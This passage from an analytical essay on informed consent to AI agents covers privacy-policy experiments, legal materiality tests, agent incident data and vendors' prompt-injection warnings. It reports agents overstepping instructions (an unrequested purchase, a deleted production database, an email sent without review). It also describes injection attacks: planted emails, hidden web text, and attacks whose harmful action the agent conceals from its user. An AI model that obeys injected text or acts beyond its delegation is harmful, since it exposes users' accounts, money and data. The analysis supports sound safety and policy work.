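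### Attempts at repair

The simplest remedy is to make the text short and show it to everyone. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld (2016) in which almost 80% of people who had to follow a link to a privacy statement agreed without opening it. Another group saw the 451-word statement directly and spent close to a minute on it, about half the time needed to read it in full. That is a large improvement on spending 14 seconds on a document ten times as long.

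Labels can shorten a text further, but they can also mislead. Android grouped its permissions under large headings, and put the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money". In Felt and colleagues' survey, 35% of respondents asked about this permission knew that it let an app place calls, but 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. The researchers recommend naming risks instead of technical resources, such as replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan".

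*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that tested several remedies. The team included Brett Frischmann, the law professor who calls consent by clicking a sham. It started from the idea that a company should have to show that people understood the important terms. The researchers asked 293 parents of young children to decide whether a child could use a learning website. The parents read its privacy policy in one of six formats, then answered six questions from memory and needed five correct answers to pass. In three of the groups, parents who failed had to review the policy and try again.

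| How parents saw the policy | Passed first time | Passed on a second try | Found the time a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | No second try | 17% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19% | No second try | 19% |
| Highlighted, with short explanations | 21% | 7 of 38 | 41% |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 42% | 6 of 28 | 31% |
| Highlighted, in six timed sections | 31% | No second try | 24% |
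| Highlighted, with explanations, in six timed sections | 15% | 16 of 47 | 44% |

The evidence that the slides work best is weaker than the table suggests. The groups' average scores did not differ significantly. Their pass rates did, but after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the only two groups that differed reliably were those given the slides and the format in the last row. The slides also presented the key terms as questions and answers, which may have prepared parents for the quiz as much as for the decision. Even with slides and a second try, only 26 of 48 parents passed.

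Short explanations barely changed first-time pass rates on Ma and colleagues' quiz for parents. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues got much better results by rewriting an information sheet for drug-trial volunteers, but their participants could look up the answers in the sheet, while Ma and colleagues tested what parents remembered. The median parent in the plain-text group had looked at the policy for ten seconds. The slides raised the median to 70 seconds.

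Parents were poor judges of their own understanding. Two survey questions covered whether parents had fully read the policy and whether they understood it. In the plain-text group, about 82% of the answers were positive, although only 17% of the group had passed. So asking users to confirm that they understand, as OpenClaw's installer does, is a weak check.

In three groups, parents could consent whatever their quiz score, and 97.3% of those who failed consented. They may have known more by then than their scores suggest, because the website had just shown them the correct answers. But 31 of the 32 parents in these groups who passed also consented, so passing made no visible difference to the choice. The parents may have thought the policy harmless, or they may not have taken a decision about an unfamiliar website in a paid study very seriously.

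A company could refuse to accept consent from anyone who fails such a quiz. A minute of slides and six questions might be reasonable before someone connects an agent to her savings, though it would be absurd for every website to require them. The company would then have to turn away willing customers who failed.

AI tools that explain terms are another possible remedy. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) presents one that uses a language model to assess privacy policies interactively. Such a tool could save reading time and translate legal language, but users would have to trust its account of a document they had not read. Its account also cannot include what the document leaves out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of AI developers' privacy policies, found that nearly every developer described some data practices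 only in secondary policies, so an accurate summary of the main policy would have missed those practices.

### Whether it is rational not to read

People may have good reasons for skipping the terms. McDonald and Cranor valued leisure at $4.48 an hour, so 27 minutes spent reading a platform's terms would cost a user about $2. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the terms contain a clause that would cost her $500, and that she would refuse to join if she saw it. Reading would save her 50 cents on average, which is less than the $2 her time is worth. If she would join anyway, reading would save her nothing. But if the clause could cost her $20,000 in savings, reading would be worth $20 at the same odds.

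Shoppers' behaviour partly fits this reasoning. Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had less of a reputation to rely on. People can also leave the reading to others, but this works only for matters that reviewers discuss. In Felt and colleagues' laboratory study, 22 of 25 people considered reviews when choosing an app, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. By contrast, in 148,552 visits to software sellers, Bakos and colleagues found only three shoppers who had consulted a page about licence terms on a consumer or technology site.

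Even if not reading is rational, non-readers have not necessarily consented to the terms they skipped. The students who joined NameDrop lost nothing by ignoring its terms, since no court would have made them give up a child, but hardly anyone would say they had consented to do so. They could safely skip the terms because the law would protect them from the worst clauses whether or not they had agreed to anything. The argument that not reading is rational therefore supports the claim that non-readers may be no worse off, but it shows at most that they consented to the sort of terms they would expect, which is close to Llewellyn's blanket assent. Kar and Yu, in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, make a similar distinction in contract law, proposing a method for telling which parts of a privacy policy add enforceable terms and which are boilerplate that courts should not enforce.

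Someone who thinks that enabling an agent is sufficient consent can reply that the user had a fair chance to read the terms. This reply is strong for a single agent, because ten minutes of reading is not much to ask of someone who is about to hand over her mailbox. It is weaker when hundreds of other companies also ask her to read their terms, since she cannot tell which are worth reading until she has read them. A company that knows its product is unusually risky can help by putting the main risks on the setup screen, where they stand out from the usual terms.

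### From fixed documents to agents

AI developers' policies change more often than the licences and policies in these experiments, which stayed the same while people read them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* reports that several developers' policies changed during its analysis, and that users may not receive adequate notice when a secondary policy changes but the main one does not. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), a review of the terms of common language models, adds that people who skip the original terms probably skip the updates too.

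A more important difference is that the quizzes had right answers. Ma and colleagues could mark parents' answers because the policy stated what data the website might collect and share. A user who got full marks on a quiz about an agent's terms would know who bears the loss if the agent deletes her mail, but not how likely the deletion is, and the company may not know either.

Android permissions also had fixed meanings. An app with permission to read the calendar could not add events to it. An agent with full access to a mailbox may archive, answer or delete a message, depending on how it interprets an instruction. The Android developer's difficulty is also greater with agents, because an agent that controls a web browser may be able to do almost anything its user can do there, and no list of separate permissions would show the user what it cannot do.

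In other ways, agents' users seem more likely to read and understand what they agree to. Android showed its permissions once, before the app had done anything, whereas an agent's permission prompts appear while it works. People also install agents less often than they visit websites, and those who try experimental ones may know more about software than most. The share of shoppers who opened a licence in 2007, one or two in 1,000, is therefore a poor guide to how many people read a warning like OpenClaw's, which appears on the screen during setup. The Android results on understanding are harder to dismiss, because people gave wrong answers with the permission in front of them, and the system was much simpler than an agent.

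## Which agent risks a user has to be told about

A setup screen that a user reads for a minute can describe only a few risks, and somebody has to choose them. Courts have faced a similar problem in medicine, where doctors have to disclose material risks, meaning those that would matter to a person deciding whether to go ahead. Judges have disagreed about whether the test should be what doctors usually disclose, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know. These tests do not bind software companies, but they are a useful guide to what informed consent to an agent would require.

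### Whose view of a risk counts

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, had a spinal operation for back pain. When his mother asked whether it was serious, the surgeon, William Spence, answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence later testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

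Most American courts that had considered what doctors must tell patients asked whether doctors customarily disclosed the risk. The D.C. Circuit rejected that test in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom, and feared that courts would mistake the lack of one for a custom of staying silent. They also objected that the test let doctors alone decide what patients would hear. Under the judges' own test, a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to find it significant. A very small chance of death or serious disability may be material. Doctors need not mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection.

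The UK Supreme Court added to this test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. She told her obstetrician more than once that she was anxious about a vaginal delivery, but the obstetrician did not mention the risk because she believed that most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby suffered a severe injury from lack of oxygen. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would attach significance to it. The court took this rule from an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye had not been told of a risk to the other.

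The lower courts had asked whether Mrs Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean if she had known about the very small risk of grave injury to her baby. The Supreme Court said they should have asked about the much larger risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, which is itself an emergency and endangers the mother. A company could make the same mistake by warning users of a remote chance that an agent will lose a mailbox without mentioning that it sometimes goes beyond its instructions, although the second fact could do more to change which settings they choose.

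The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against deceptive selling, and its test applies to companies directly. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) counts information as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice of a product or her conduct regarding it. The FTC normally presumes that information about a product's purpose, safety, effectiveness or cost is material. But it treats leaving out a helpful fact as deceptive only if the omission leaves consumers misled by a claim or by their own reasonable expectations.

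The FTC's test suits agents well because it refers to conduct. In *Canterbury*, a patient who had not been told about a risk could recover damages only if a prudent person would have refused the treatment because of it. A user has more choices than a patient deciding on an operation, because she can keep the agent but block it from deleting mail. A warning that led her to do this would be material under that test, even if no warning would have made her give up the agent.

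If custom set the standard, companies would have to disclose very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collected information on 30 widely used agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents had agent-specific safety evaluations. A judge looking for a custom would find that companies mostly don't disclose this information, as the D.C. Circuit had feared.

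### What 695 incidents reveal

A company has to disclose only what it knows or should know, and public records of failures help establish what that is. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), draws on two databases holding 3,754 records of AI incidents. It identifies 695 in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it, and sorts them into 12 failure modes, allowing an incident to fall under several.

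They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants, so they also recorded how much each system did on its own. In 453 incidents, a person took part at every step. The other 242, which they call high-autonomy, involved systems closer to what "AI agent" usually means.

| Failure mode | All incidents | High-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses the boundary of what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
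| User cannot tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
| People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or what its role is | 88 | 25 |
| User cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| User sees the failure but has no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 13 |
| User becomes dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |
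| Old permissions extend to new activities | 44 | 28 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 42 | 20 |
| User cannot see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |

Boundary crossing is the largest group, but it covers very different events. In one low-autonomy case, an Asian student asked an image tool to make her photograph look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In a high-autonomy case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A user of a shopping agent would need to know about overreach like the second case. If Operator had only been able to report prices, it would have returned a list instead of buying the eggs.

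Of the 60 failures that users saw too late, 54 involved high-autonomy agents, the largest contrast between autonomy levels for any type of failure. In one case, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds, so a stop button would have been little use.

A user cannot work out from these figures how likely any failure is. Suppose that newspapers report 20 failures by one agent, which has carried out 10 million tasks, and five by another, which has carried out 100,000. The first has one reported failure per 500,000 tasks and the second has one per 20,000, a rate 25 times as high. Nobody knows the total number of tasks from which the 695 incidents came, or how many failures went unreported. Wang and colleagues warn that their sources may favour severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. They also checked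 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

Incident records are better evidence of what a company should know. After the Operator case, a company that sells a shopping agent can hardly say it had no reason to expect an unrequested purchase. To learn how often its own agent oversteps, the company has to run tests. *DelegationBench* (2026), for example, measures whether models ask for approval when they should.

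### Delegation regret

The reasonable-person test depends on what users care about, so evidence of that is also relevant. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports that users can regret an agent's action even when they think it did the job well. The paper calls this "delegation regret".

The researchers selected 20 computer-science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 who had answered a survey. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student gave OpenClaw five tasks in the same order: finding a payment deadline, writing and sending an email to a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking which file to submit for an assignment. The documents were invented, and the agent used a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

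The students most wanted the agent to ask before acting in the email task, where the average score was 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. They also trusted the agent least in that task, at 3.10, and all 20 commented that it had sent the email without asking. They least wanted it to ask in the assignment check, although the researchers had designed that task to have the highest stakes. In that task the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting it.

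Pochampally and colleagues conclude that users often tolerate imperfect output but not unauthorised action. Their experiment cannot really show which bothers people more, because it had no condition in which the agent produced wrong output. The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, so the quality of the email may explain some of the distrust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected the ratings.

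It is also debatable whether sending the email was unauthorised, since the task called for the agent to send it. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The study is therefore better evidence that people want to see a message before it goes out, even if they have asked for it to be sent. A reasonable user would want to know that an agent may send a message without showing it to them first.

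### A disclosure for an email and shopping agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that answers a user's email and shops with her saved card. The table below gives a possible disclosure, with invented figures, and applies the *Canterbury*, *Montgomery* and FTC tests to each item.

| What the user learns | Reasonable person | This particular user | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reach:** "The agent can read all your mail, including password-reset links, and spend up to your card's limit." | Material, since few people would think of the reset links | Matters more to a lawyer with clients' letters in her mailbox | Material as a central feature; leaving it out could mislead |
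| **What cannot be undone:** "It may send emails without showing you first. You cannot recall them, and some orders are final." | Material, though most people know that sent mail stays sent | Matters more to someone writing to an employer | Material, since it could change her settings |
| **Overstepping:** "In our tests it did something the user had not asked for in 1 task in 500." | Probably material, especially if the action could be serious | Clearly material if she has asked whether it obeys instructions | Misleading to omit if advertisements promise that it does only what she asks |
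| **Who pays:** "If it buys the wrong thing, you pay unless the shop gives a refund." | Material to a buyer, though the medical cases concern injury and not who pays for it | Matters more to someone with little money | Likely to be material, like cost and warranties |
| **How to stop it:** "Press Stop in the app. This will not cancel orders it has already placed." | Material, since people expect a stop button to work | Matters more if she will be away from her computer | Misleading to advertise the button if it often fails |

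*Delegation Rights* would add to what users are told how long the agent's access lasts and which actions need separate confirmation. It also says that cancelling access should stop any pending work, so the company should tell users if it doesn't. Some information, once shared, is as hard to take back as a sent email. In an example from *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, an agent gives its user's address to one restaurant, fails to make a reservation and moves on to another.

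Overstepping is the hardest item to write. The company needs to know how often this agent oversteps under the settings the user will choose, and ordinary users may misread that rate. The Supreme Court also said that a risk's materiality cannot be reduced to percentages, because it depends on how the harm would affect the person and what alternatives she has. One unrequested action in 500 tasks might be acceptable if the worst result is an unwanted order of a dozen eggs, but not if the agent can delete everything in a mailbox.

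Unlike doctors, sellers don't have to discuss alternatives, but the safer alternative to an agent is often another setting in the same product. The company could tell the user, "You can also have it write drafts that you send yourself." This may help her more than another warning, because it gives her a way to reduce the risk.

A shopping agent may also serve somebody other than its user. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* warns that agents are ideal for surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set each customer's price. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which developers who steer a model's output towards objectives users do not expect would probably be deceiving consumers. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal does not identify a single deceived consumer.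 But the 1983 test may already cover an agent that claims to find the best deal while favouring shops that pay its developer, because a reasonable buyer would expect it to search on her behalf.

### Who should choose the short list

Each of these additions is reasonable, but together they could obscure the most important information. Both courts recognised this danger. The D.C. Circuit refused to require "full" disclosure, and the Supreme Court said that doctors do not fulfil their duty by bombarding patients with technical information. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with parents, the median reader spent 70 seconds on the slides. That would allow 14 seconds for each of five items, but less than six for each of the 12 failure modes. Moving the rest to a linked page would keep the screen short, but few users will follow the link, and the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading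 claim.

The D.C. Circuit left the initial choice of which risks to disclose to the doctor, because usually only the doctor can identify the dangers. An agent's developer is in a similar position, since it has the test results and users' complaints. But Spence and Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician withheld a risk because patients who knew about it might refuse the treatment the doctor preferred. A company likewise has most reason to leave out the risks that would put customers off. A court can correct this only after something has gone wrong, and few people would sue over a loss as small as the price of a dozen eggs.

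A regulator could instead require the same headings for every agent, which would let users compare products. It would not lose sales by disclosing a risk, though it might be slow to add new kinds of failure. It could test the list by showing an extra item to half of new users and checking whether they chose stricter settings than the other half. Stricter settings would be good evidence that the item is material, but a lack of effect would prove little, because almost all of the parents in Ma and colleagues' experiment consented whether or not they had understood the policy.

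Standard headings also cannot cover what matters to a particular user. Doctors learn what matters to a patient by talking with them, and a setup screen could do a little of this by asking whether the mailbox contains work correspondence or whether the user has a backup. The agent might infer the answers from the user's mail, but reading it requires the access she is still deciding whether to give.

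The best arrangement is probably for a regulator to set a few headings and for the company to fill them in and take responsibility for the accuracy of what it writes. A company that had never measured how often its agent oversteps would then have to say so, and a reasonable user would want to know that too.

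## What vendors' warnings about prompt injection achieve

Several companies warn users about prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, email or document. Some also publish how often such attacks succeed in tests. If being open about an agent's risks can make users' consent informed, these disclosures should do so.

### Why a logged-in browser agent is exposed

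A browser agent receives both its user's request and the pages it visits as text, and it can mistake one for the other. Text that an attacker puts on a page may be invisible to a person looking at it. George Chalhoub of University College London, quoted in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025), says that AI browsers collapse the boundary between data and instructions.

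Ordinary browsers use sandboxing to limit the harm a malicious page can do, which stops code on one website from reading data in another tab. Sandboxing does not stop a hijacked agent, because the browser treats the agent as a trusted user who may see and act on every site (University of Sydney, 2025). If the agent's owner is logged in to her email and her bank, an attacker who redirects the agent can get into both accounts without her passwords.

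OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the company's browser, Atlas, by an automated attacker OpenAI had built to look for weaknesses. The attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. Outsiders have found weaknesses too. Futurism's *Agent Grift* recounts that researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, got Perplexity's browser Comet to follow a hidden instruction by pointing it at a public Reddit post.

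Summer Yue's agent deleted her email without any attacker involved. With prompt injection, an attacker can see which injections fail and try others, so a defence that works today may not work next month.

### What the companies tell users

OpenAI wrote on 22 December 2025, two months after it released Atlas, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had given a similar warning earlier that month, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*. OpenAI lists forwarded emails, unwanted payments and deleted files among the possible results of an attack. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless a task requires a login, to check what it asks them to confirm, and to avoid vague instructions such as "whatever action is needed".

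Microsoft softened its warning about experimental agents in Windows. In November 2025 its support page advised people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", as Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* recorded. By June 2026 the page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), instead recommended that they "read through this information and understand the security implications". Microsoft now asks people who don't understand the risk to learn about it, rather than to leave the feature off, and gives no advice to those who read the page and still don't understand. The page's list of updates does not mention the change.

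In the rest of the warning, Microsoft still stated bluntly that hidden instructions can lead an agent to steal data or install malware. It also gave users more control. At first, turning the feature on gave agents access to six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures. Newer versions of Windows prompt the user for permission before an agent uses these folders.

Someone who turns the feature on may never open the support page. Rudra (2025), in *Microsoft's New Windows AI Feature Comes With Warnings About Malware*, reproduces the dialog that leads to the setting. The dialog's only warning is that the feature is still being tested and "may impact the performance or security of your device". An administrator who accepts this turns the feature on for everyone who uses the computer, so other members of a household may see no warning.

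Anthropic sells Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets its model work in the user's browser. Its help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, warns that the risk of prompt injection "is not zero" and strongly advises against using the extension to manage bank accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts that hold sensitive company data. But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* promotes the extension as a way to reach internal dashboards and suppliers' websites through the user's existing logins. A customer who strictly followed the safety advice might have to give up some of the uses she bought the extension for.

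The table below shows how well these warnings cover what a user would need to know. "Full" means the user could learn the point from the warning alone.

| Warning | Cause | Likelihood | Worst outcome | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's December 2025 post | Full: instructions hidden in emails, files and pages | Partial: the problem will last, but no rate | Full: lost money, emails or files | Full: stay logged out, check confirmations, give narrow tasks |
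| Microsoft's support page | Full: hidden content overrides the agent's instructions | None | Full: stolen data or malware | Full: leave the feature off or close folders to the agent |
| Microsoft's dialog | None | None | Partial: unspecified effect on "security" | Partial: cancel |
| Anthropic's help page | Full: instructions hidden in web content | Partial: a rate from internal tests of an older model | Partial: stolen data, but not stolen money | Full: use a separate browser profile, avoid sensitive accounts, approve actions manually |

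All three companies explain the cause well, but on pages users have to seek out. The dialog users see while deciding scores worst. Overall, the warnings are weakest on likelihood, although companies could say more about it than they do.

### What the published rates mean

In August 2025 Anthropic tried 123 attacks on an early version of its browser extension while the extension worked without asking for approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before the company added safeguards and 11.2% afterward. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

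Anthropic has since switched its tests to stronger attacks devised by professional testers. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, 16.7% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. With the safeguards of 2026, which include an automated review of each action, none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in August 2026, when testers hid instructions in material the agent was processing. The companies used different attacks, so readers cannot tell from these figures whose agent is safer.

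A rate per attack also understates what a persistent attacker can do. VentureBeat reports tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the model probably resisted in some situations and was easy to fool in others, and an average doesn't show which. Later models do better here as well. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

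Anthropic's help page gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08%, from internal tests of Opus 4.8 with known attack techniques. If the true rate is 0.08%, a user whose agent meets one attack a year can expect a successful one about every 1,250 years, while a user whose agent meets ten a day can expect almost three a year. Users can't tell which case is closer to their own, because none of these rates includes how often agents meet attacks in ordinary use. Attackers can estimate their own prospects more easily. At the same rate, an injection on a page that a million agents visit would succeed against about 800 of them.

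### What browser warnings achieved

Companies have long warned people about dangers on the web, but early laboratory studies suggested that these warnings did little good. In a 2006 study, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked past a warning without reading it, and only one could later tell the researchers what it had said. Laboratory results can be misleading, however, because participants feel safe and want to finish the task.

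In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) instead recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million warnings in their own browsers. The users had agreed to share usage data. Some warnings were about sites that spread malware or tried to steal passwords (phishing). Others were about errors in a site's security certificate, which may mean that someone is intercepting the connection or only that the site's owner has made a mistake. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past.

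| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back from malware and phishing sites in both Chrome and Firefox, but the certificate warning stopped most Firefox users and only a minority of Chrome users. Firefox's certificate warning showed a policeman, had "untrusted" in its title and took three clicks to bypass, compared with one in Chrome. Akhawe and Felt doubt that the extra clicks mattered much, because 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third.

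The researchers also doubt that the warnings' appearance explains the whole gap. Chrome blocked some important sites with certificate errors, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. This could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also saved a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at each visit. Someone who turned back from one site but visited another nine times would therefore click past one warning out of two in Firefox and nine out of ten in Chrome. Because the researchers did not assign warnings at random, they could not separate the effect of the design from these differences.

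Chrome users seemed to take in some of what they read. They clicked past 81.8% of warnings about an unrecognised certificate issuer, but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. The type of error made much less difference in Firefox, where the main warning did not name it.

Technical skill did not make people more cautious. In Chrome's most experimental version, which attracts advanced users, people clicked past 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate in the standard version. Linux users clicked past 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and some of these people may have judged correctly that their computers were safe. Still, there is reason to doubt that Microsoft's original wording would have deterred everyone it should have, because people who are confident that they understand the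 implications may also take more risks.

### Habituation and understanding

Repetition may have weakened Chrome's certificate warning, which reappeared on every visit to the same site. During the study, which lasted about five weeks, each copy of Chrome that showed certificate warnings showed 3.7 on average. The equivalent averages were 2.8 for malware warnings and 1.9 for phishing warnings. People also clicked past the largest share of certificate warnings and the smallest share of phishing warnings. This fits habituation, but certificate warnings are also more often false alarms, so people may have had good reason to ignore them. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention when warnings were more frequent, and CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that they advised designers to show fewer.

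A browser warning can protect people who do not understand it, because anyone who turns back from a dangerous site is safe from it. Malkin and Egelman's *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018), which surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users, notes that better designs had persuaded more people to heed warnings, but that earlier research suggested many still did not understand them. A user who reads a warning about prompt injection and goes ahead with an agent, however, has given informed consent only if she understood what might happen.

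The companies' warnings about agents are also harder to act on than a browser's. A browser warning appears at the moment of danger and concerns one site, which the user can avoid, while a help page has to cover every site the agent might visit. The nearest equivalent to a browser warning is a pause that Anthropic has built into its extension. When its software detects a likely injection, Claude may stop and check with the user, who then has a particular page and action to judge. Users will keep heeding these pauses only if they are rare and usually justified, and the pauses cannot help with attacks that the software misses.

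### Whether users can spot an attack

OpenAI offers a Watch Mode for some tasks. Anthropic tells users to "keep an eye out for unexpected behavior" and to stop the task if Claude visits unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. This advice depends on attacks looking strange. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this in its final response. In one example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails and receives an ordinary one, but the agent has also done what the attacker wanted. She might catch the attack if she followed every step, since the answer doesn't reveal it.

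People also miss attacks aimed at them directly. For *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), Chen, Ma and colleagues altered pages from real websites in 234 ways and tested them on six agents and 39 people. Some pages showed a privacy policy that contained malicious commands and falsely justified collecting data irrelevant to the task. The researchers report that 97.4% of participants consented to such policies. The commands also worked 66–74% of the time on agents built on models such as GPT-4o, which are much older than those in Anthropic's latest tests. People probably missed the commands because they skip policies, while the agents read the text and obeyed it. Chen and colleagues conclude that human supervision alone cannot guarantee safety.

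That experiment measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they could understand a warning about one. The evidence on understanding such warnings is mostly expert opinion. Chalhoub thinks most people who download AI browsers do not know what they are sharing, "so they're not really opting in knowingly". Zenity Labs, a group of security researchers, objects that OpenAI leaves the choice between logged-in and logged-out use to people who are usually unaware of the risks.

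### Candour or a transfer of blame

Defenders of the warnings can say that the companies have told people about a known danger, which TeGenero failed to do before its London drug trial. OpenAI says that being "clear-eyed" about the trade-off between an agent's power and its security is part of building responsibly. A user who reads its post can keep the agent away from her accounts, or decide that the time it saves is worth the risk. No company can guarantee that an agent will resist every attack, so one that promised this would leave her worse informed.

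Critics suspect that the warnings shift responsibility to users, the people least able to prevent the harm. When Atlas came out, Willison wrote that its main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. Anthropic tells users on its help page, "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf", including purchases and messages. It does not explain whether a payment that an attacker induced would count as an action on the user's behalf. Even if the responsibility statement would not hold up in court, it may discourage users from complaining.

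A company can be candid about a risk without shifting the blame to users. For example, it could publish the same warning and promise to refund any money its agent sent to an attacker. The warning would then help users decide whether to use the agent, without making them pay when the company's defences failed.

A user's responsibility also depends on whether she can do what the warning asks. Staying logged out protects her accounts even if an attack succeeds, because the agent cannot reach them. Microsoft (2025) applies the same principle to its browser agent, reasoning that a model can do less harm if it cannot access sensitive data or take dangerous actions. So a user who ignores this advice on a task that needed no login bears some responsibility for the result. She bears much less if she followed the advice to stay alert but missed an attack that left no trace in the agent's answer. Someone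 who wants an agent to answer her email cannot keep it logged out, so she has to either accept the risk or do without the agent's help.

Anthropic's own figures support critics who call prompt injection a defect. The company cut the success rate of its stronger attacks from 16.7% to between zero and 0.3% in under a year, partly with better models and partly with better safeguards. The company could therefore fix most of the risk that a user accepted in November 2025, even if some will always remain. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido, doubts that such work can remove the underlying problem. He says in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) that agents lack clear limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow.

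OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That would be true whether an agent fell for one attack in five or one in 10,000. A user who hears only that statement cannot tell whether the risk comes with any browser agent or whether a competitor has already reduced it, and she might accept the risk in the first case but not in the second.

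## Whether error rates can be explained to ordinary users

A user who learns that an agent falls for one attack in 10,000, or fails at one task in 50, still has to make sense of the number. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people understand such figures, mostly in medicine, and they know fairly well how to present a risk. The risks of agents are harder to explain than those of drugs, mainly because companies rarely have a figure that fits the task a user is about to delegate.

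### Risk literacy

Risk literacy is the ability to understand and use information about risks. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Berlin Numeracy Test, four short questions hard enough to distinguish between well-educated people, many of whom get full marks on easier tests. In one question, 20% of the mushrooms in a forest are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other mushroom has a 5% chance. How likely is a poisonous mushroom to be red?

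Imagining 100 mushrooms makes the answer easier to find. Twenty are red. Four of the red mushrooms and four of the other 80 are poisonous, so half of the poisonous mushrooms are red.

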